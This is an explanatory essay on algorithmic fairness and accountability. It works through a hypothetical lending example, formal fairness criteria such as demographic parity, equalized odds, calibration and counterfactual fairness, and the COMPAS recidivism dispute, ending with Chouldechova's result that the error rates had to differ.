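# Can AI Systems Be Made Fair and Still Be Held to Account?

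## What do "fair" and "accountable" mean for a system that makes predictions about people?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make, or help make, decisions about people treat those people justly. Banks use such systems to pick borrowers, employers to screen job applicants, welfare agencies to look for fraud, and American courts to help set bail. Algorithmic accountability concerns the organisations behind the systems. It covers who has to explain a decision, who has to correct a wrong one, and what happens to them if they don't.

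Most of the disputes concern predictive systems, which combine a model that estimates an unknown fact about a person, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, with a rule that turns the estimate into a decision. In the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers argued about how to measure discrimination, then largely dropped the subject. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, dates the current movement to a little over a decade ago. Its best-known case is from 2016, when journalists accused COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, of treating Black defendants unfairly.

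### From past records to a decision

Not every automated decision rests on a prediction. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three kinds of automation. An agency can write its existing rules into software. It can train a model to imitate its staff, as when software learns to grade essays the way teachers did. Or it can use a computer to find patterns in past records that predict an outcome it cares about, and act on the predictions, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization. A lender that learns from earlier borrowers' repayment histories is an example of this third kind.

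The lender starts with its records of past borrowers. Each record has some features (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label, repaid or defaulted, which is the answer the model has to learn. A training procedure finds the weighting of the features that best reproduces the labels. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score, such as a 70% chance of repayment. The lender sets a cut-off, approves applicants who score above it and refuses those who score below it.

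A score of 70% describes a group of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that such a prediction can be accurate if seven in ten people with that score turn out as predicted, whatever happens to any one of them. One bad outcome therefore does not refute the model, which will matter when someone tries to complain.

The score also doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000. Lending then pays on average only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, since at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × $1,000) equals the expected loss (0.2 × $4,000). If those amounts change, so does the cut-off, even though the model stays the same. A lender can at least calculate this, but a bail decision weighs liberty against safety, and Narayanan complains that most research avoids the question of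 how to do that. As an exception, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people, asking them to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents dreaded even short stays so much that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

Unfairness can enter this process at the start, through who is included in the data. A lender knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. If its officers spent twenty years turning away most applicants from one part of town, the records contain little about how those people would have repaid. It is hard to reconstruct what an unprejudiced officer would have decided because accepted and rejected candidates may differ in more than their race or sex, as Barocas (2019) notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. A model trained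 on biased records will also seem to perform well when its builders test it on more of the same records. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the mismatch between training data and the people a model later scores as a recurring fault of predictive optimization. Chance can also lead to unfair predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so the model marks down the next Jamila for her name.

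The label is another way in. Police forces want to predict crime, but what they have on file is arrests, and officers choose whom to arrest. The standard example comes from medicine. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care, and found that it underestimated how much Black patients stood to gain. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as the label, as a stand-in for need, and Black patients in equally poor health had cost less. The usual moral is that the developers picked a bad proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise a less comfortable possibility: perhaps the healthcare system really did want to cut costs, in which case the label matched the goal perfectly and the goal was the problem. (They also see an advantage in having to choose a label at all. Housing authorities that write priority rules by hand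 often leave their reasons obscure, whereas a prediction target has to be explicit.)

Deleting race or sex from the records does not remove the information, because other features can reveal it. A first name may be correlated with race, and a degree in mathematics is correlated with sex. Features can also be too coarse to distinguish people who pose different risks. An insurer that knows only the colour and model of a car will charge a careful driver of a red sports car for other people's accidents. Similarly, people from poor neighbourhoods who would repay their loans have few ways to show a lender that they differ from their neighbours.

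The last step is setting the cut-off, which fixes how many creditworthy people the lender is willing to refuse in order to avoid one default. Even a single cut-off for everyone can produce very different refusal rates in different groups. Unfairness can enter at any of these steps, but Black, Naidu and colleagues find in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that developers often just enforce one arbitrarily chosen fairness measure instead of checking each step.

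### A lending example

A hypothetical lender illustrates the measures. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and its model approves some of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Repayers approved | 480 | 320 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 | 60 |
| All approved | 560 | 380 |
| **Base rate** | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
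| **True positive rate** | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 80/400 = 20% | 60/600 = 10% |
| **Precision** | 480/560 = 85.7% | 320/380 = 84.2% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here the share who would repay a loan. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom the model approves. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay.

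A "positive" is a prediction of yes, which can be good or bad for the person depending on the question. When a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, a false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults, while a false negative hurts a deserving applicant by denying a loan they would have repaid. In bail decisions, the question is usually whether the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive can mean jail for somebody who would not have reoffended.

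(No real lender could fill in this table, since it never learns what the people it refused would have done.)

The model looks fair by some comparisons and unfair by others. Applicants who would repay have an 80% chance of getting a loan in either group, and approved applicants are about equally likely to repay. But the lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, and applicants who would default are twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Each formal fairness criterion requires one such comparison to come out equal. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing among the criteria. The model predicts correctly for 800 people in group A and 860 in group B, so it is more accurate for the group it approves less often.

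All these complaints are comparative, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, because they set one group's treatment against another's. A person can also have a complaint that involves no comparison, because the decision about them was wrong, arbitrary or impossible to understand. In the table, 200 people have such a complaint because they were refused loans they would have repaid, 120 in group A and 80 in group B. Equal rates between the groups do not resolve their complaint. Some also doubt that a single definition of fairness can cover every case. Shea (2026), reviewing *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports Margaret Mitchell's argument that no "Platonic" definition of fairness exists and that fairness takes shape only in a particular context.

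The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and people who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

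### What it takes to answer for a decision

If the lender is accountable, the 200 applicants who would have repaid but were refused can expect it to give reasons for its decisions, correct them when somebody shows they are wrong, and face consequences before a court or regulator.

These duties fit the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies to machine learning. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The lender is an actor, and the forum might be an applicant, a regulator or a newspaper. For any given system, one still has to decide who answers to whom, for what and in which circumstances. Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular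 phrase "accountable algorithms" because a program has no obligations, and talk of its accountability distracts from the people who do.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that we should demand reasons for a model's decisions, even though nobody can see inside a loan officer's head either, because a credit model replaces a whole lending department, which has files, procedures and appeals. They cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons precisely because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error.

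Correcting mistakes is the duty most easily lost when decisions are automated. An applicant can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may have no box for it. In one automated assessment for state-provided home care, the assessor entered that an amputee had no foot problems, which a human reader would have caught at once.

Narayanan cites the Netherlands, where the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal, and the prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Narayanan writes that such systems often run on flawed data and leave the accused no way to appeal.

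Accountability requires more than transparency. A forum needs to see what it is judging, but a lender could publish every weight in its model and still owe no applicant a reply. Accuracy doesn't make a system accountable either. The invented lender's model is right about 83% of all applicants, but that figure doesn't explain why the bank rejected a particular creditworthy person. Conversely, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that people may accept a rather inaccurate process as a good one if they can understand and contest it.

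### Why operators escape blame

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for ordinary software. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revised the list for systems that learn from data.

The oldest problem is "many hands". One firm may collect the lender's data, another supply a ready-made model, and a third write the software library, while the lender's staff choose the label and the cut-off. When a refusal is wrong, each can blame another. The number of hands also makes it less clear whom the lender must answer to. If a model makes more errors about one group, the lender might owe an account to the whole group, which ran the higher risk, or only to the member who lost a loan. Complaints mostly come from individual members, although fairness statistics describe the group.

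Another barrier to accountability is that programmers dismiss bugs as unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because every statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. Its developers can treat each missed cancer as one of the expected 6% of errors, and if errors rise well above that level, they can blame a bug.

They can also blame the computer, which is Nissenbaum's third barrier. If the detector performs within its guaranteed error rate, its makers can say that it is working as specified, without acknowledging that people chose the specification. Cooper and colleagues also give a real case. When journalists charged COMPAS with racial bias, its maker, Northpointe, used the mathematical conflict between measures of fairness as an excuse and pointed to a measure on which the bias did not show up.

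The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Vendors claim trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out and disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, which means compensating the victim, from accountability, which means coming forward to answer for the harm. A legislature can impose liability even where nobody can trace the fault, and Cooper and colleagues favour doing so for harms that many parties helped cause.

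Their argument is conceptual. The tumour detector is hypothetical, and they do not count how often such excuses succeed. They also give a counterexample. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to find and fix discriminatory outputs, when the field could have dismissed these as just another bug.

### Two claims

That example bears on a disagreement about how fairness and accountability relate. One claim is that making a system fairer makes its operator less accountable. To even out the numbers between groups, the lender has to adjust its model or its cut-offs, and the true reason for a refusal then includes an adjustment made to change a group total. Operators can also use a passed fairness test to deflect criticism. Narayanan describes vendors of hiring software who advertise their bias audits but have never, as far as Narayanan knows, let independent auditors test whether the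 products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. In Narayanan's experience, it has been much harder to win explanations and appeals than to get statistical disparities fixed. Narayanan leaves open whether the push for fairness makes matters worse or merely fails to help.

The opposing claim is that an operator can have both fairness and accountability. A lender that wants equal error rates has to measure them, so it must keep records and write down how it chose the label and the cut-off. A regulator would ask for much the same documents. Fazelpour (2024) gives the claim some philosophical support in *Disciplining deliberation*. He argues that a mathematical trade-off, between accuracy and fairness or between accuracy and interpretability, does not prove that the underlying values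 conflict, although researchers and policy-makers often take it as proof.

Suppose the invented lender changes its model to approve more of group B, and an applicant it still refuses asks why. If making the model fairer reduces accountability, the lender will find it harder to give a true and useful answer, or to correct the decision without upsetting the balance between the groups. If fairness and accountability are compatible, it can answer at least as well as before.

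## How can fairness be defined precisely?

The simplest definition of fairness requires a lender to leave protected characteristics out of its model. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, fails because other features can stand in for the missing one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call such stand-ins redundant encodings. They cite an informal study that inferred whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male Facebook friends, so deleting a man's own answer from his profile would have hidden little. Banks have also used stand-ins on purpose through redlining, the practice of refusing to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because of the race or poverty of the people who live there.

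Ignoring a protected characteristic such as race can make a fair price unfair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine a car insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive but knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to that race. An insurer that records race can subtract the point and charge for aggressiveness alone. An insurer that ignores race can use only the taste for red, so it overcharges careful drivers of that race.

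Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a stricter version of unawareness called equal treatment. An auditor works out how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the audited model treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. A lender that uses income at all is likely to fail this test if incomes differ between groups, because the contributions of income will usually differ too.

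### Comparing rates between groups

The best-known definitions of fairness compare a model's results, not its inputs, across groups. In the lending example, let D be the lender's decision (1 for approval), Y the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and G the applicant's group (A or B). Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant from group A.

| Criterion | What must match | Group A | Group B | Result |
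|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 56% | 38% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80% and 20% | 80% and 10% | Fails |
| Equal precision | Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 84.2% | Nearly passes |
| Calibration within groups | Share who repay at each score | Unknown | Unknown | Can't tell |

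**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

A looser version, based on an American legal rule of thumb, requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The lender fails that too, since 38/56 is 68%.

Parity doesn't restrict which members of each group get loans. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could approve creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen by accident, because a lender with little data on a group will choose badly within it. It can also be malicious. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can later point to their failures. Parity also rules out a perfectly accurate model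 if, for example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, because approving exactly those people would produce unequal approval rates.

**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares people whose true outcome is the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the case y = 1) and equal false positive rates (the case y = 0). A perfect model always meets this requirement. **Equal opportunity** is a weaker version that keeps only the y = 1 case, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The lender satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because its false positive rates differ between groups.

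Weather forecasts are a hard case for equalized odds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who, a year ahead, predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were about as good as possible. Yet on the days that stayed dry, the forecaster had given the first city an 80% chance of rain and the second 20%, which violates equalized odds. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were no different from the second city's. But nobody could have identified those days in advance, and the two cities did have different chances of rain.

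Equal opportunity also assumes that Y is accurate. If Y records arrests instead of crimes, as Kusner and colleagues point out, a model can have equal true positive rates and still reproduce the pattern of police patrols. Every criterion that uses Y has this problem, including the next two.

**Equal precision**, or predictive parity, requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

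The lender misses this standard by one and a half percentage points. But precision describes only the people who got loans, so a lender can meet the standard while refusing almost everyone in a group who would have repaid. Suppose it approved 32 repayers and 6 defaulters from group B, instead of 320 and 60. Precision would still be 84.2%, but the lender would refuse 368 of the 400 people in group B who would have repaid.

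**Calibration within groups** applies to scores. If S is the score, then for every value s and each group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Calibration requires that about 70% of people with a score of 70% repay, in both group A and group B. The lending table records decisions but not scores, so it doesn't show whether the lender's model is calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to discriminate with calibrated scores by giving every member of a group the group's average. In the lending example, everyone in A would score 60% and everyone in B 40%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, including the 400 who would repay.

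The criteria conflict with one another, as the failures in the table suggest. Hardt and colleagues also call them oblivious, because they depend only on the decision or score, the outcome and the group, and ignore what the features mean. They illustrate this limitation with two imaginary worlds. In one, the best predictor of repayment combines an applicant's financial activity with a feature like the language they speak at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals their group. In the other, repayment depends on wealth alone, and wealth happens to differ between the groups. Using language looks like profiling, whereas using wealth does not seem directly discriminatory. But Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires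 information about the features, which the next two definitions are meant to supply.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues start from individuals. Their definition, **individual fairness**, requires a lender to treat similar applicants similarly. It needs a measure of distance, d(x, x′), which is near 0 if applicants x and x′ are alike for the purpose at hand and near 1 if they are very different. If M(x) is the lender's chance of approving x, then for every pair of applicants

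|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary cut-off breaks the rule. A lender that approves everyone above 80% and refuses everyone below gives applicants at 81% and 79% chances of 1 and 0, which is allowed only if the two are as different as people can be. To comply, the lender has to let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score, and so decide some cases by lot. (It could also give everybody the same chance, which always satisfies the condition and is useless for lending.)

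This definition depends on how the distance between people is measured. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means to be similar. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distance is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose a distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Machine learning might help to compare people within a group, but they think comparisons across groups may need human judgment. A credit score already serves as a crude distance, but if past discrimination has lowered one group's scores, the distance reflects that discrimination.

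Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) refine this approach in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* by learning the distance from simpler human judgments. They ask people questions like "is person i more similar to j or to k?" and fit a weighted distance over the features to the answers. They prove that the method converges quickly to the true distance if the answers follow a standard statistical model of comparisons. In their experiments, fairness under the learned distance led to similar fairness under the true one. This makes the distance easier to obtain, but somebody still has to choose the people who answer.

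Individual fairness also puts few limits on how differently a system can treat dissimilar people, and Dwork and colleagues themselves give a hard case. A protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members fall into a low-credit cluster, along with an equal number of other people. Everyone else falls into a high-credit cluster that is very dissimilar to the first. A hostile lender can send an insulting advertisement to the whole low-credit cluster. This treats similar people identically while driving away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of the lender's other customers.

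### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Kusner and colleagues ask whether the same person would have got the same decision as a member of another group. If X stands for the person's other features and D(G←g′) for the decision they would have got had their group been g′, **counterfactual fairness** requires, for every person and every alternative group g′,

P(D(G←g) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(G←g′) = d | X = x, G = g)

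Calculating this takes a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an equation for each arrow's target. In the insurance example, race and aggressiveness both affect the taste for red cars, and aggressiveness also affects accidents. Take a driver from the race with the extra point, whose taste for red cars is 3. The analyst first works backwards to find the driver's unobserved aggressiveness, which is 2. The analyst then switches the driver's race and recalculates everything race affects, so the taste for red cars falls to 2. An insurer that charges more for a taste for red cars would have charged this driver less, which makes its pricing unfair, but one that charges only for aggressiveness would have charged the same. A simple way to comply, as Kusner and colleagues prove, is to use only factors that the protected characteristic does not cause.

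This definition can rule out even accurate predictions. Suppose group membership affects employment because some employers are prejudiced, and employment affects repayment. Group membership then causes some defaults, so a lender that knew exactly who would repay would be unfair under the definition if it acted on that knowledge. Kusner and colleagues accept this result. They would have the lender predict from factors that the prejudice doesn't affect, such as qualifications. Some applicants approved on this basis will still default because an employer turned them away, and the definition doesn't specify who should bear that loss.

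The verdict is also only as reliable as the causal diagram. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that a model is counterfactually fair relative to the true causal structure of the world, which an analyst can only approximate. The diagram also determines how counterfactual fairness relates to simpler definitions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without hidden common causes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the idea that the two are the same. At the least, demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. A lender could satisfy parity by approving the cautious half of group A and the reckless half of group B, even though many people would have got a different decision in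 the other group.

### Can race or sex be varied on its own?

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual causal diagram of this case has one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats the direct arrow as the measure of intentional discrimination.

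Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagram itself. Its mathematics assumes modularity, meaning that one can change any cause while leaving the other mechanisms as they were. They argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait, like shoe size, that causes other things. In their view, many supposed effects of sex, which might include being steered towards certain subjects, are part of what being a woman means in a society. If so, nobody can change sex while holding them fixed.

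In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on CVs and sent them to employers. The white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) that such a result is usually taken to show that race caused the worse treatment. Some scholars instead propose a narrower cause that an experimenter can vary. Greiner and Rubin suggest the employer's perception of race, though *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports the criticism that perception doesn't capture everything race involves. Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", any of which may cause worse treatment.

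Mossé and colleagues think race itself can be the cause, just as colour can. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, we can truthfully say either that the crimson caused the peck or that the red did. Red can be a cause even though nobody can change it without changing the crimson, because the two describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Race, likewise, is a coarse description of many finer facts about a person and their society, and changing race means changing some of those facts. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that race can't be a cause. The practical difficulty remains, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge, because the analyst must state which finer facts make up race. If one analyst counts an applicant's neighbourhood as part of race and another counts it separately, they may disagree about whether the same lender discriminated.

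Two recent proposals respond by changing the comparison. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares a complainant's treatment with that of people who resemble her as she would have been with a different protected characteristic, rather than people whose features are identical to hers. If the characteristic shaped her income, for example, she is compared with people who have the income she would otherwise have had. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold the characteristic fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another result. If an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority, a minority applicant must be qualified to get the job, while a majority applicant gets it either way. On this definition, unfairness is a difference in people's opportunities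 or in the effort they would need to make.

### Overlapping groups

A model can be fair to each of several large groups and unfair where they overlap. Suppose half the applicants in each group of the lending example are men and half are women, and that the people who would repay divide equally between the sexes. The lender might approve them like this:

| Applicants who would repay | Men | Women | Total |
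|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Group B | 130 of 200 (65%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Total | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The lender meets equal opportunity between groups A and B, and between men and women. Yet a creditworthy man in group B has a 65% chance of a loan, compared with 95% for a creditworthy woman in the same group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common fairness methods often pass tests on single characteristics but fail badly on combinations of them.

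One can't simply demand fairness for every possible subgroup. The people a model got wrong are themselves a subgroup, and any imperfect model treats them terribly. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for subgroups that a simple rule over protected characteristics can pick out, such as "men in group B". For each one, their definition of **subgroup fairness** sets a limit γ:

(size of the subgroup) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

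For true positive rates, size means the share of all applicants who belong to the subgroup and would repay. For men in group B, that share is 200 out of 2,000, or 0.10, and the gap is 0.15, so the product is 0.015. The lender fails if γ is 0.01. But because the gap is weighted by size, a lender can treat a small group badly and still pass. If the lender refused all ten creditworthy members of a minority, the product would be 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004, which is below γ.

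The weighting is there because small groups produce unreliable rates. A lender that gave every creditworthy applicant an 80% chance of approval would still approve six or fewer in a group of ten about one time in eight. Ferrara proposes replacing the fixed limit with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group. The test also shows when a group is too small for the data to reveal a disparity of a given size, and reporting this is more honest than declaring the lender fair.

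Finding the mistreated subgroup is difficult, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a standard learning problem. If a simple rule based on protected characteristics predicts the lender's decisions better than guessing, that rule picks out a group the lender treats differently. No known fast method solves this problem in every case. But ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used them to roughly equalize false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected characteristics in a dataset on crime.

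Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently did the same for calibration. A score has **multicalibration** if it is approximately calibrated for every sufficiently large subgroup that a given class of simple computations can identify. These subgroups may overlap and needn't involve a protected characteristic. This prevents a lender from ignoring differences within group B by giving everyone in it a score of 40%. Suppose 300 members of B have held the same job for five years and 240 of them would repay. A simple rule can identify this subgroup, so the lender's scores for its members have to reflect their 80% repayment rate.

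The two approaches can conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions within both populations, even if this produces more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews. Equalizing the error rates would distort a medical prediction. But multicalibration only prevents a learner from adding to the unfairness already in its data. If an employer's past discrimination lowered a group's incomes and so its repayment rates, a multicalibrated score will accurately reflect those lower rates.

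Newer work changes what the definition covers and how strictly it applies. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) extends the definition from averages to other properties of an outcome, such as its median. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need anyone to specify the protected groups. Meta runs it in hundreds of its production models. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) checks the predictions for every subgroup in the data against what the observed outcomes support. If no prediction is consistent with all the subgroups an applicant belongs to, the model makes no prediction, and the lender has to decide some other way.

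## Why can the definitions not all be satisfied at once?

The conflict between the definitions drew public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. One woman in its story had four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 out of 10 and did not reoffend. A man with two armed robberies on his record scored 3 and later committed grand theft.

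Two cases prove little, so the reporters also checked the scores in bulk, using a method described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the reporters treated both medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend. The counts below cover the Black and white defendants they could follow.

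| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Base rate** | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| **True positive rate** | 1,369/1,901 = 72% | 505/966 = 52% |
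| **Precision** | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score. Among defendants who did reoffend, the score was wrongly low for 48% of white defendants, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. It relied instead on precision, arguing that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by a researcher who later analysed the dispute, notes that the two sides hardly differed over the facts. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also found that white and Black defendants reoffended at similar rates at each level of risk. Among people with low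 scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores.

Flores and his co-authors also objected that ProPublica tested the reoffending scores on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. The county, however, was using the scores on people awaiting trial. Another objection was that ProPublica grouped medium scores with high ones. But ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores as positives, and the false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, a larger gap in relative terms.

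A more serious mistake went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. The data therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones, and precision falls to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But the gap in precision, which Northpointe had relied on being small, grows from four points to six.

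The outcomes in the data are arrests, not crimes, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says valid measures of actual offending are notoriously difficult to obtain. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies three causal methods to the COMPAS dataset and estimates a racial bias of 12% to 19% against Black and Hispanic people. The mathematical conflict between the definitions depends on a difference in base rates, and the true rates may be closer together than the recorded ones if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct.

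### Why the error rates had to differ

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that ProPublica and Northpointe had described different sides of the same equation. The equation follows from the four counts in any table like the one above. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The true positives number TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate.
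2. The false positives number FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate.
3. Precision is the share of positives that are true, so false positives divided by true positives equals (1 − precision)/precision.
4. Dividing line 2 by line 1 gives the same ratio, and N cancels: FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − precision)/precision.

Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

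If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor, the odds of a positive outcome, differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too.

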